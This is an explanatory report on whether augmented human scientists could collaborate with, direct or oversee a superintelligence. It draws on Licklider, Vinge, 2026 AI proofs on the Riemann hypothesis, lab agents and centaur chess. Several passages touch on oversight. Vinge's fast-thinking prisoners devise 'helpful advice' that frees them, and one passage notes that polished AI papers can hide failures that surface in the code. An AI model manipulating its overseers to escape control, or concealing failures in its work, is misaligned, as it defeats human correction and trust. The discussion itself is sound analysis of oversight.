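# Could an augmented human scientist collaborate with or direct a superintelligence?

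## What would it mean to collaborate with or direct a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, including science. None exists yet. If someone builds one, it will presumably do research, and human scientists will want to know whether they can still contribute to that research, choose its topics, or even understand it. Some writers think only an augmented scientist could, meaning a human researcher who has gained abilities from AI tools, brain implants, genetic change or emulation in a computer. Writers on computing were giving different answers to this question before the personal computer existed.

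### Superintelligence

The definition above follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost any area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. A computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue could qualify, whether or not it was conscious. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as intellects, even though they can do things that no individual can. He pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

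In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and does best on tasks that split into parts. Present-day science does not qualify, because the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains, a requirement that Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

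How well a person could follow a superintelligence's work would depend on which of the three forms it took. A person could in principle follow the notebooks of a speed superintelligence, since a person might have taken each step in them, but there would be centuries of work to read. A person inside a collective superintelligence might understand one part of the work and take the rest on trust, roughly as members of large scientific teams already do. With a quality superintelligence, a person might be unable to understand even a single step. The first two cases may not last, because Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others.

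AI in December 2026 does not meet the definition of superintelligence, but it has overtaken people in parts of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that AI-assisted work had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In physics, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe AI programs that found experimental designs that no human physicist could find, and laboratories have carried out many of these experiments. Nobody knows how far this ability extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raised the possibilities that superintelligence is close, or that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Evidence from 2026 therefore comes from AI that is superhuman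 only in some areas, and it applies to a superintelligence only with some caution.

### The augmented scientist

The routes to an augmented scientist differ in how much of the scientist they change. AI tools extend what a person can do without changing the brain. An implant would connect the brain directly to a computer. Genetic change would alter the brain, most likely before birth. Emulation would go furthest, by running a working copy of someone's brain as software, which could run faster than the original or in many copies.

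With enough augmentation, the distinction between the scientist and the superintelligence disappears. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up", interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biology might improve the human intellect. On the last two routes, the augmented scientist is the superintelligence and no longer needs to direct one. So the interesting cases are those in which augmentation has raised a person well above today's best researchers but the machine is still far ahead.

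### Four roles

People use "working with AI" for several relationships, any of which can exist without the others. Suppose a superintelligence is developing a malaria vaccine, and a human scientist is on the project.

A scientist working with a superintelligence on a vaccine is a collaborator if the vaccine would be worse, or arrive later, without the scientist's contribution. Obtaining a blood sample that the machine had no other way of getting would meet this test. Effort does not count, so spending a year refining an experiment that the machine could have designed better in a minute would not be collaboration.

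A scientist directs a superintelligence only if the research changes when the scientist's aims change. Suppose the scientist comes to care more about tuberculosis. If the machine then switches from malaria to tuberculosis, the scientist is directing it. The scientist is a director in name only if the machine continues with malaria, or if it talked the scientist into the new preference to suit its own plans. A health minister with no knowledge of immunology could pass this test.

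An overseer must be able to notice a wrong or harmful result or plan, and to stop or correct it. For example, a scientist overseeing a vaccine trial must be able to recognize that the vaccine will damage the liver and have the power to halt the trial. One way to test whether a scientist has this role is to plant faults in the work and count how many the scientist finds and fixes. This is a better test than a long record without accidents, since there may have been nothing to catch. The scientist also needs to check more than the finished paper. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that polished papers by AI systems can hide failures that show up only in the code and the record of the work.

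An interpreter explains results that the machine has already produced. The explanation succeeds if other people can then predict or do something they could not before. Without the interpreter, the vaccine would work just as well, but people would not understand why. Krenn and Champion think that a machine's solution to a problem people cannot solve must contain new ideas and tricks for people to learn, but that learning them can be extremely hard.

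Job titles are a poor guide to who holds which role. *Autonomous Research Agents* uses an existing scheme in which the human is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and treats the choice among these as a design decision for each task. A designer can use the scheme to assign a person a role, but not to determine whether the person makes a difference in it. For example, an approver who signs everything would fail the overseer's test.

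The distinction between collaborating and directing also helps in reading recent proposals for the future of science, because several give up the human collaborator and treat this as little loss. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) bases its test for delegating research to AI on human understanding and human direction. To meet the understanding requirement, the scientific community must remain able to explain, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keep the skills to do so. Since the framework starts from what science is for, it would hold even if AI outperformed every human researcher. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) keeps people for setting social objectives, evaluating consequences, taking part in interpretation and governing the systems. Only one item on its list, "embodied and historical understanding", looks like something a collaborator might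 bring to the discovery itself.

### From symbiosis to metahuman science

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) set out an early and detailed division of labour between scientists and computers. He modelled the partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. His case rested partly on a small study from 1957 in which he was the only subject and recorded how he spent his hours of technical work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he spent several hours converting the data into comparable form, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found that his choice of what to attempt depended embarrassingly often on how much clerical work it would take.

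Licklider concluded that computers should do the routine work while humans set the goals, formulated the hypotheses, chose the criteria and evaluated the results. In this report's terms, the human would be collaborator, director and overseer at once. But Licklider expected people to set the goals only "at least in the early years", and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, which made symbiosis an interim arrangement. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

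The same paper describes a less flattering role for people in some automated systems of the 1950s, where the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. Licklider suggested that such systems might be called "humanly extended machines". An operator in one of them could pass the test for a collaborator for years without coming close to passing the test for a director.

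Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more interested in how much the human partner could improve. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) set out a research programme for this. An edited version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined augmentation to include both comprehending faster or better and gaining a useful degree of comprehension of something previously too complex. Augmentation improves a whole system, made up of a human being, artifacts, language, methodology, and the training to use them. A change in one part can affect the rest. For example, Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts with the sweep of a stylus, and argued that a writer who can rearrange text so easily can also manage more complicated trains of thought.

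This rested on Engelbart's view that people learn and act in small steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. He held that they solve large problems because their tools and methods divide the problems into steps of the right size. If he was right, the size of a superintelligence's discovery would not by itself prevent a person from following it. But something would have to divide the work into steps that fit a human mind, and there would have to be few enough steps for someone to complete in a working life.

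While Licklider and Engelbart planned for partnership, the British statistician I. J. Good expected machines to replace people in scientific work. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Vinge later quoted, he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition makes human oversight depend on advice from the machine being overseen.

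Vinge took up the consequences that Good had left alone. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed only "weak superhumanity", and even that looked uncontrollable. In Vinge's example, prisoners who thought a million times faster than their jailers could surely use years of their own time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The same ratio would be a problem for a scientist who wanted only to direct the machine, because taking an eight-hour day to consider a request for instructions would keep it waiting for some 900 years of its own time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different quality of mind, and Vinge doubted that people could reach it by speed alone, any more than a dog that lived a thousand years in fast motion would arrive at a human insight. Readers of the essay argued over how wide the gap would be. In an online exchange (Finney, Hanson and colleagues,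 1998), Finney considered the analogy that such a being would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which would seem to make any attempt to understand it hopeless.

Vinge saw some promise in intelligence amplification, which means making humans more intelligent, and thought it would probably be easier to achieve than pure AI. He proposed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, and decision software that would take guidance from its users as well as inform them. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he wasn't convinced, because amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite" and would still have the competitiveness that humans evolved over millions of years.

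Ted Chiang's short story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* in June 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, do all the new science and share it by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. The remaining human scientists have become interpreters. Some decipher translated metahuman papers, others take metahuman devices apart to find the principles behind them, and a few study metahuman laboratories from a distance. Critics liken this work to researching bronze smelting when steel tools are freely available. The editorial's best reply is that humans might notice applications that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that lets adults upgrade gradually to the metahuman level, which offers some hope that interpreters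 could become collaborators again. The story is fiction, not evidence about real science, but it describes a form of augmentation that adults could not benefit from because it had to begin in the embryo. People who talk of humans "merging" with machines can easily forget that possibility.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys later gave a more exact account of why such scientists would be stuck. He distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which machines carry out at least part of science and humans deal with it, from an automated scenario, in which machines carry out all of it. Hybrid science already presents what he called the anthropocentric predicament, in which people must understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. People in the hybrid scenario still design models and simulations to suit human readers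 as well as computers, but in the automated scenario there is no longer any pressure to make them suit humans.

Humphreys also called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Both definitions are relative to the person, so a process that is essentially opaque to a scientist might cease to be so if augmentation changed the scientist's brain. Opacity also does not settle whether people may rely on a result. Humphreys observed that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its display is accurate.

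Brandon Boesch, in an essay for Aeon, places present-day science at an advanced hybrid stage, in which people still choose the questions, interpret the results and determine progress. Boesch's automated scenario begins when machines set their own research agenda. They might build a model that predicts to the second how any given leaf will decay, a project that no human funding body would support. On this reading, a human scientist directs a superintelligence only if people still set the research agenda.

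### Four answers

The literature contains four main answers to whether a human scientist could still take part.

- Humans drop out, because machines that do every part of science better will neither need human contributions nor wait for human instructions.
- Humans keep direction without understanding, as in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), where the scientist may become a "principal" who underwrites the actions of AI delegates.
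- Humans can understand anything, given enough time and good enough tools, so that a superintelligence's work would be slow going for them but never closed.
- Humans keep up only if they augment themselves first, before the machines have moved out of reach.

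## What do human researchers contribute when AI does frontier work today?

Two 2026 results on the Riemann zeta function come close to a comparison between expert and non-expert guidance of an AI. Both came from people working with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In August, the person instructing Claude was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. In October and November, the person was a number theorist who had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since his student days.

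### The August result on the zeta function

The zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros are the inputs where it equals zero. Some zeros are easy to locate. The rest determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Mathematicians have not proved the hypothesis, but over the decades they raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line to 41.6 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude raised it to 67.2 per cent.

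The work began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the choice of mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, separate instances of Claude that each had their own assignment. They ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. The two sessions together used 31 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going".

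A longer account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, describes who did what in the second session. Claude compiled it from the logs, and no human edited it. The instance of Claude that talked to Sumner, which the account calls the coordinator, did almost no mathematics itself. It wrote the assignments, read the reports and decided what to try next. When it gave Sumner a list of six steps, from an easy one up to the hypothesis itself, Sumner replied that it should do all of them at once. Sumner also suggested some mathematical ideas early on, which led to three of the first thirteen lines of attack. All three failed. When repeated attempts failed at the same obstacle, Sumner took this as a sign of progress, but the coordinator disagreed, saying it had only rediscovered what the experts already knew.

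The breakthrough followed a request for more ideas, about 21 hours into the session. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the transcript, in which Sumner wrote only that the coordinator should do option (c) and then come up with "more ideas and directions". The coordinator proposed seven and launched four without waiting for Sumner to choose.

One of the four concerned the Weil form, which mathematicians can calculate from either the zeros of the zeta function or the prime numbers. On a finite set of test functions, the form becomes a matrix with positive and negative eigenvalues. A zero on the critical line can add one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair can add one positive and one negative. The coordinator told a subagent to use the primes to limit the number of negative eigenvalues, since this might limit the number of zeros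 off the line.

The subagent found no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute, and concluded that this approach did not work. It counted the positive ones instead. Suppose that a stretch of the complex plane contains N zeros, with N₀ on the line and the rest in P pairs off it, so that N = N₀ + 2P. The number of positive eigenvalues, n, is at most N₀ + P, which equals (N + N₀)/2, so N₀ ≥ 2n − N. The subagent used the primes to show that n is at least about three quarters of N, so at least half of the zeros must be on the line. The run took about three and a half hours. The first item on the subagent's list of ways its argument might be wrong was that the result was too strong to be new.

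The coordinator also thought the result was probably wrong, and sent three more subagents to look for the error. They found one gap, which they could repair. Sumner then asked for two thirds instead of one half, a request the coordinator had predicted three minutes earlier. The coordinator assigned one subagent to tune the existing argument, which barely improved it. It assigned another to reduce the loss from the off-line pairs, and recommended a technique. That subagent didn't use the technique and instead found a new inequality, which gave two thirds. A better choice of test functions then raised this to 0.6725.

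Of the 60 subagents the coordinator launched, two supplied the core ideas, 30 tried to make progress on the hypothesis but failed or produced work that wasn't used, and 13 checked other subagents' work. At both decisive steps, the coordinator chose a useful object to study but then pointed the subagent in the wrong direction. The coordinator's mistaken advice did little harm because the subagents were free to ignore it.

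In its account, Claude calls Sumner's part "thin in content and decisive in direction". In the paper on the result, Claude (2026) takes credit for the argument and its verification, and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Sumner was a director in the sense of the previous section, since the subagents' work changed when Sumner asked for two thirds. It is harder to say whether Sumner was a collaborator. Claude at first doubted that it could make meaningful progress, and Anthropic thinks Sumner's encouragement helped it get over this. Without Sumner, the result might have come later or not at all. But a simple program that sent "keep going" every few hours might have done as well, and an AI with a more accurate view of its own abilities would need neither. A superintelligence would presumably have such a view, so this kind of contribution is unlikely to last.

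Sumner's lack of training may even have been an advantage in deciding to ask Claude about the hypothesis. Most serious mathematicians would regard an attempt on it as a waste of time, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*. Claude had possibly learned the same attitude from its training data.

Other people contributed more mathematics than Sumner did. Claude's proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with a recent series of papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. Their work supplied much of what the proof needed, though none of them took part in the session. Experts also examined the result, which Sumner could not do. One subagent had estimated only about a 40% chance that the two-thirds theorem was correct, and the coordinator concluded that a person should read it next. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Ralph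 Furman and Levent Alpöge, then studied the proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, looked at the paper at short notice, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a version for the proof assistant Lean.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Three months later Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and after graduating from Harvard in 2014 he told a Turkish television channel that he dreamed of solving this problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, citing the BBC, reports that he worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. The day after the announcement, two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed that the proof is correct.

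Alpöge described the work in a four-page statement on his website, and thezvi quotes much of it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The work started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof for function fields, a simpler setting in which mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, which is roughly how many times a function is zero at the same point. Mathematicians can detect multiplicity by differentiating the function, but they can't differentiate a whole number in the same way, so the argument does not carry over to the ordinary primes.

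Alpöge's first contribution was to see how to get around this in a simplified version of the problem, where he planned to combine two quite different ideas, one of which was itself new. He then guided the work to a realistic setting that resembled the simplified one. The ideas from the simplified version led the two of them to consider a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an operation that turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetrical function, into another. Each lift would serve part of the purpose that multiplicity serves in Stepanov's argument.

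Claude suggested how long the chain should be: about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of similar moments. Some reports divide the credit differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length, whereas Alpöge wrote of the chain as something the two of them arrived at together.

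Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", after he had guided the work to the right setting. He gave no date for this, but the statement includes a timeline that Claude compiled. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026), the timeline runs from 6 October, with an entry called "Stepanov determinant", to 16 November, with "GRH", the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which the proof also covers. So Claude took the lead at some point within those six weeks.

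By the end Alpöge could no longer follow all of the proof. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that he had not mastered some of its mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. He said in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". The gaps in his understanding did not make the proof less certain, because he released it in Lean and a computer could check every step.

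Mathematicians disagreed about this, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* recorded. Steven Strogatz of Cornell called the pair a very skilled AI jockey on a very fast AI horse. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Both may be right, since they are talking about different roles. A jockey helps win a race without being able to run like the horse. Conrad's complaint is that Alpöge could not yet act as an interpreter. Alpöge accepted this, since he said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

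### How much did expertise matter?

These two cases give some support to the view that a non-expert can get an improved bound out of Claude but only an expert can get a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Sumner's requests would have been much the same for any problem, while Alpöge chose a particular analogy and knew where to look for a setting in which it might work. Further encouragement could not have extended the August method to the full hypothesis, since the coordinator itself judged that the method could never reach all of the zeros. A human or an AI had to start again from a different idea, and Alpöge did much of this in the autumn.

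But the two cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of expertise. Alpöge spent weeks on the problem, while Sumner spent days. They may also have used different models, since Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The cases were not independent either, because Alpöge had studied the August proof before he began.

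He may also have had help from another company's AI. On 6 October, the first date in his timeline, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians saw as a step toward the full result. thezvi takes the "Stepanov determinant" entry to refer to OpenAI's announcement, while other reports describe it as a step in Alpöge and Claude's own work. If thezvi is right, Claude's guidance came partly from human expertise and partly from a rival model's output. But the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof used many familiar ideas, and his first impression was that the Riemann proof was very different.

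Both cases are also successes. Nobody has counted the experts who spent six weeks with Claude on a famous problem and made no progress, or the amateurs who told it to believe in itself and got nonsense. The accounts also come from the participants, who are Anthropic employees and Claude itself. Anthropic sells Claude, and Alpöge's announcement came the day after the company's shares began trading. The Lean checks can verify the proof, but not the participants' accounts of who contributed which ideas.

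The change in Alpöge's contribution over the six weeks is more informative than the contrast with Sumner, because the person and the problem stayed the same. He contributed most at the beginning, when he was choosing an approach, and less as the argument became more technical. This could mean that people keep an advantage longest in choosing an approach. It could also just reflect that Alpöge went first. If he had asked Claude to choose the approach, Claude might have found the same one or another that worked.

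In both cases a person insisted on a goal that almost everyone else thought was out of reach. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 35 days before the announcement that a proof might come in 2050. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05 per cent chance of a proof within a 40-day window in a forecast that thezvi reproduces. Alpöge and Sumner tried anyway, out of ambition or, in Sumner's case, perhaps innocence. This is a real contribution while AI systems underestimate themselves. It would be worth much less if a company told its models to attempt every famous problem, and a person wouldn't need to give that order.

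### A division of labour in the laboratory

Laboratory science requires thinking, but someone also has to run experiments on cells, chemicals or animals and record what happens. Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) described a clear example in *Robin*. Robin is a group of AI agents built by FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. The team used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

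People chose the disease. Robin then searched the scientific literature and proposed several mechanisms that a treatment might target, along with ways to test them on cells. It used a language model to compare the proposals in pairs and rank them. The top-ranked proposal was to find a drug that would make the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, clear away debris faster. Robin proposed and ranked candidate drugs in a similar way.

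The researchers did the physical work. They treated cells with the candidate drugs and measured how much material they took up. Robin analysed the measurements, suggested more drugs, and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which the researchers carried out. One of the drugs that worked was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main part of the paper. It therefore judged each result first, and the researchers decided whether the finding was worth reporting. They tested the drug on cells, not patients, so it is not yet known whether ripasudil would help anyone keep their sight.

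Licklider had expected people to form the hypotheses and computers to do the routine work, but here it was closer to the reverse. The researchers clearly pass the test for collaborators, because there would have been no result without their lab work. But much of what they contributed was manual work and equipment, and a technician with no views on eye disease could have supplied a good deal of it. A superintelligence would also need measurements, since it could not work out by reasoning alone how a particular cell reacts to a particular drug. Whether it would need people to make them depends on how good laboratory robots become, which has little to do with how intelligent the scientists are.

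### Two tests of research skill

None of these cases was designed to measure the value of human guidance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer. An alignment failure is behaviour that an AI's developers do not want, such as deceiving users, flattering them (sycophancy) or complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The study covered ten such failures, all measurable with existing public benchmarks.

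The researchers asked AI agents to reduce each failure in a small open model by proposing training methods and data. The aim was to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without losing much of its general ability. An agent could easily succeed with a trick that worked only on the benchmarks it could see, so the team also tested the best methods on a benchmark they had held back, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. The methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked in these other tests.

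Chen and colleagues also found that the agents' best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Giving agents human ideas as their initial research direction did not improve the results. The team cautiously concluded that current automated researchers may not need guidance from experienced human researchers. The second result is better evidence of what an expert adds than the two zeta cases, because the team compared agents that had the human ideas with agents that did not.

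It is evidence about a fairly narrow kind of guidance, though, a human idea at the start of a project. In six weeks of working together, an expert could also respond to what the AI finds. People had also done an important part of the research before the agents began, by deciding that deception and sycophancy were problems and building benchmarks to measure them. The benchmarks gave the agents a score to improve, so they could try something, see whether the score went up, and try again. Much of alignment research has no such score, and neither does the decision about which failures matter.

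*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tested judgement of that less measurable kind. The researchers gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asked them to choose one from each pair, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77 per cent for humans.

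Newer models had not closed this gap, despite how much AI improved at mathematics in the autumn. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, scored below it. OpenAI's models could prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but they had apparently not become any better at telling a good research proposal from a bad one.

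With only 92 pairs, however, the numbers are not very precise. A model that guessed at random would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 runs out of 20. So the original 60 per cent is only just distinguishable from guessing, and the apparent decline since August may be noise. The gap between the models and the human estimate of 77 per cent is larger and harder to explain as noise.

Agreeing with experts also may not be the right goal. Chen and colleagues found that experienced researchers' ideas gave the agents no advantage, at least on problems with a clear score. A model that disagrees with the experts about a proposal could therefore sometimes be right. To find out how often, someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair and see which one taught people more. That would be slow and expensive with human researchers but may soon be feasible with automated ones.

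## Does a human partner still add anything once the machine is clearly stronger?

Chess players were among the first people to work with machines that could beat them. IBM's Deep Blue computer defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which both players can consult a computer during the game. Teams of a human and a computer, known as centaurs, were the strongest chess players in the world for some years. Today games between centaurs nearly always end in draws, and it is hard to tell whether the humans add anything useful.

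### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" chess tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they had three computers, four chess engines (programs that choose moves) and US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated that far below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games against them.

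According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer with 16 or 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals in 2005, while six of the eight teams that did were titled players with computers. So a human partner helped more that year than a large amount of extra computing power.

The amateurs can't have won by knowing more about chess than grandmasters did. The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov crediting their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. Similarly, the economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) that the human decided which engine to follow when the engines gave conflicting advice.

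A single tournament's result could be a fluke, so in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments that the same organisers held between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone in those years. He analysed the moves with Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine. When players were ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places. They did slightly worse than the engines on two other measures, which estimate how much each player's mistakes weakened their position.

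Regan traced the weaker results to one series of engine matches, in which the engines had more thinking time than the freestyle teams. That makes the comparison a little unfair to the teams. But a team could run several engines at once, as Cramton and Stephen did, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra engines rather than the people. The data are consistent with humans still helping in 2008, but they don't show by how much.

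### Nearly every game is now a draw

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so its world championship has become a contest between centaurs (human-engine teams). The counts below come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) for finals up to the 32nd, and from the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) for the 33rd.

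| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

Even these figures overstate how often one team outplays another. All ten wins in the 33rd final came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament. The ten players who got these wins drew all their other games and shared the title.

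The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explained that one win came after an opponent apparently entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other came against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The tournament's other games, about 120, included one ordinary win. The 34th final began in December 2024. By August 2026 the players had finished 54 per cent of its games, and Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) recorded them all as draws.

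The simplest explanation is that the humans no longer add anything. If a player's judgement still added something to an engine's, the better players should sometimes beat the worse ones, and in recent finals they haven't. Some humans may even do harm. In the forum thread *ELO rating*, one user cited a loss in an ICCF qualifier as evidence that engines still had room to improve. Another replied that even a weak engine rejects the losing move almost at once, so the player must have overruled the computer. Software can also now do the job that Cramton and Stephen did. Cowen's example is a system that combines up to ten AI players with different strategies and switches between them when one gets stuck. It is based on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and plays better than AlphaZero does alone.

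The other explanation is that humans still add something, but chess results don't show it. With good play on both sides, chess is probably a draw, so once both teams are good enough to avoid losing, extra skill can't change the result. Edwards gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In the 32nd final he spent 37 moves manoeuvring until his opponent, Sergey Osipov, advanced a pawn to a particular square. He describes the plan as outside the computers' horizon, meaning they could not look far enough ahead to see its point. But forcing the next pawn move would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. Edwards may have understood the position better than any engine, but the game was drawn after 119 moves, so the result doesn't show it.

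Edwards used to win games with such ideas. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared before the game. People and engines had overlooked it because it seems at first to lose a piece. He thinks this kind of research stopped working when engines began to use neural networks, only a couple of years before he wrote.

The federation is now trying to make games more decisive. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, announced a trial tournament whose games start from unbalanced positions, an idea borrowed from a championship for engines. In a forum thread, Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), a player in a tournament of this kind wrote that he expected 99 per cent of the games to be decisive. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel puts the share of draws in many tournaments at around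 98 per cent and describes a different trial, which will split the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 when one side finishes a drawn game with more material.

More wins would not show that humans matter, however, because any player can lose from a bad enough position. Engine testers handle this by having two engines play each opening twice, switching sides. An engine that wins one game and draws the other has outplayed its opponent. Testing centaurs this way would still only compare one centaur with another. To measure what the human adds, centaurs would have to play against the same engine running alone, with the same hardware and time.

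The correspondence chess results are only weak evidence that a human would have nothing to add to a superintelligence's science, because most research has nothing like a draw. A mathematician with a slightly better idea can prove a theorem that others can't, however rarely the others make mistakes. The game's popularity is also weak evidence that humans improve on the engine, since people can enjoy playing without doing so, although entries for the preliminary rounds of the championship rose by nearly 23 per cent in 2026.

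### Experiments on human-AI teams

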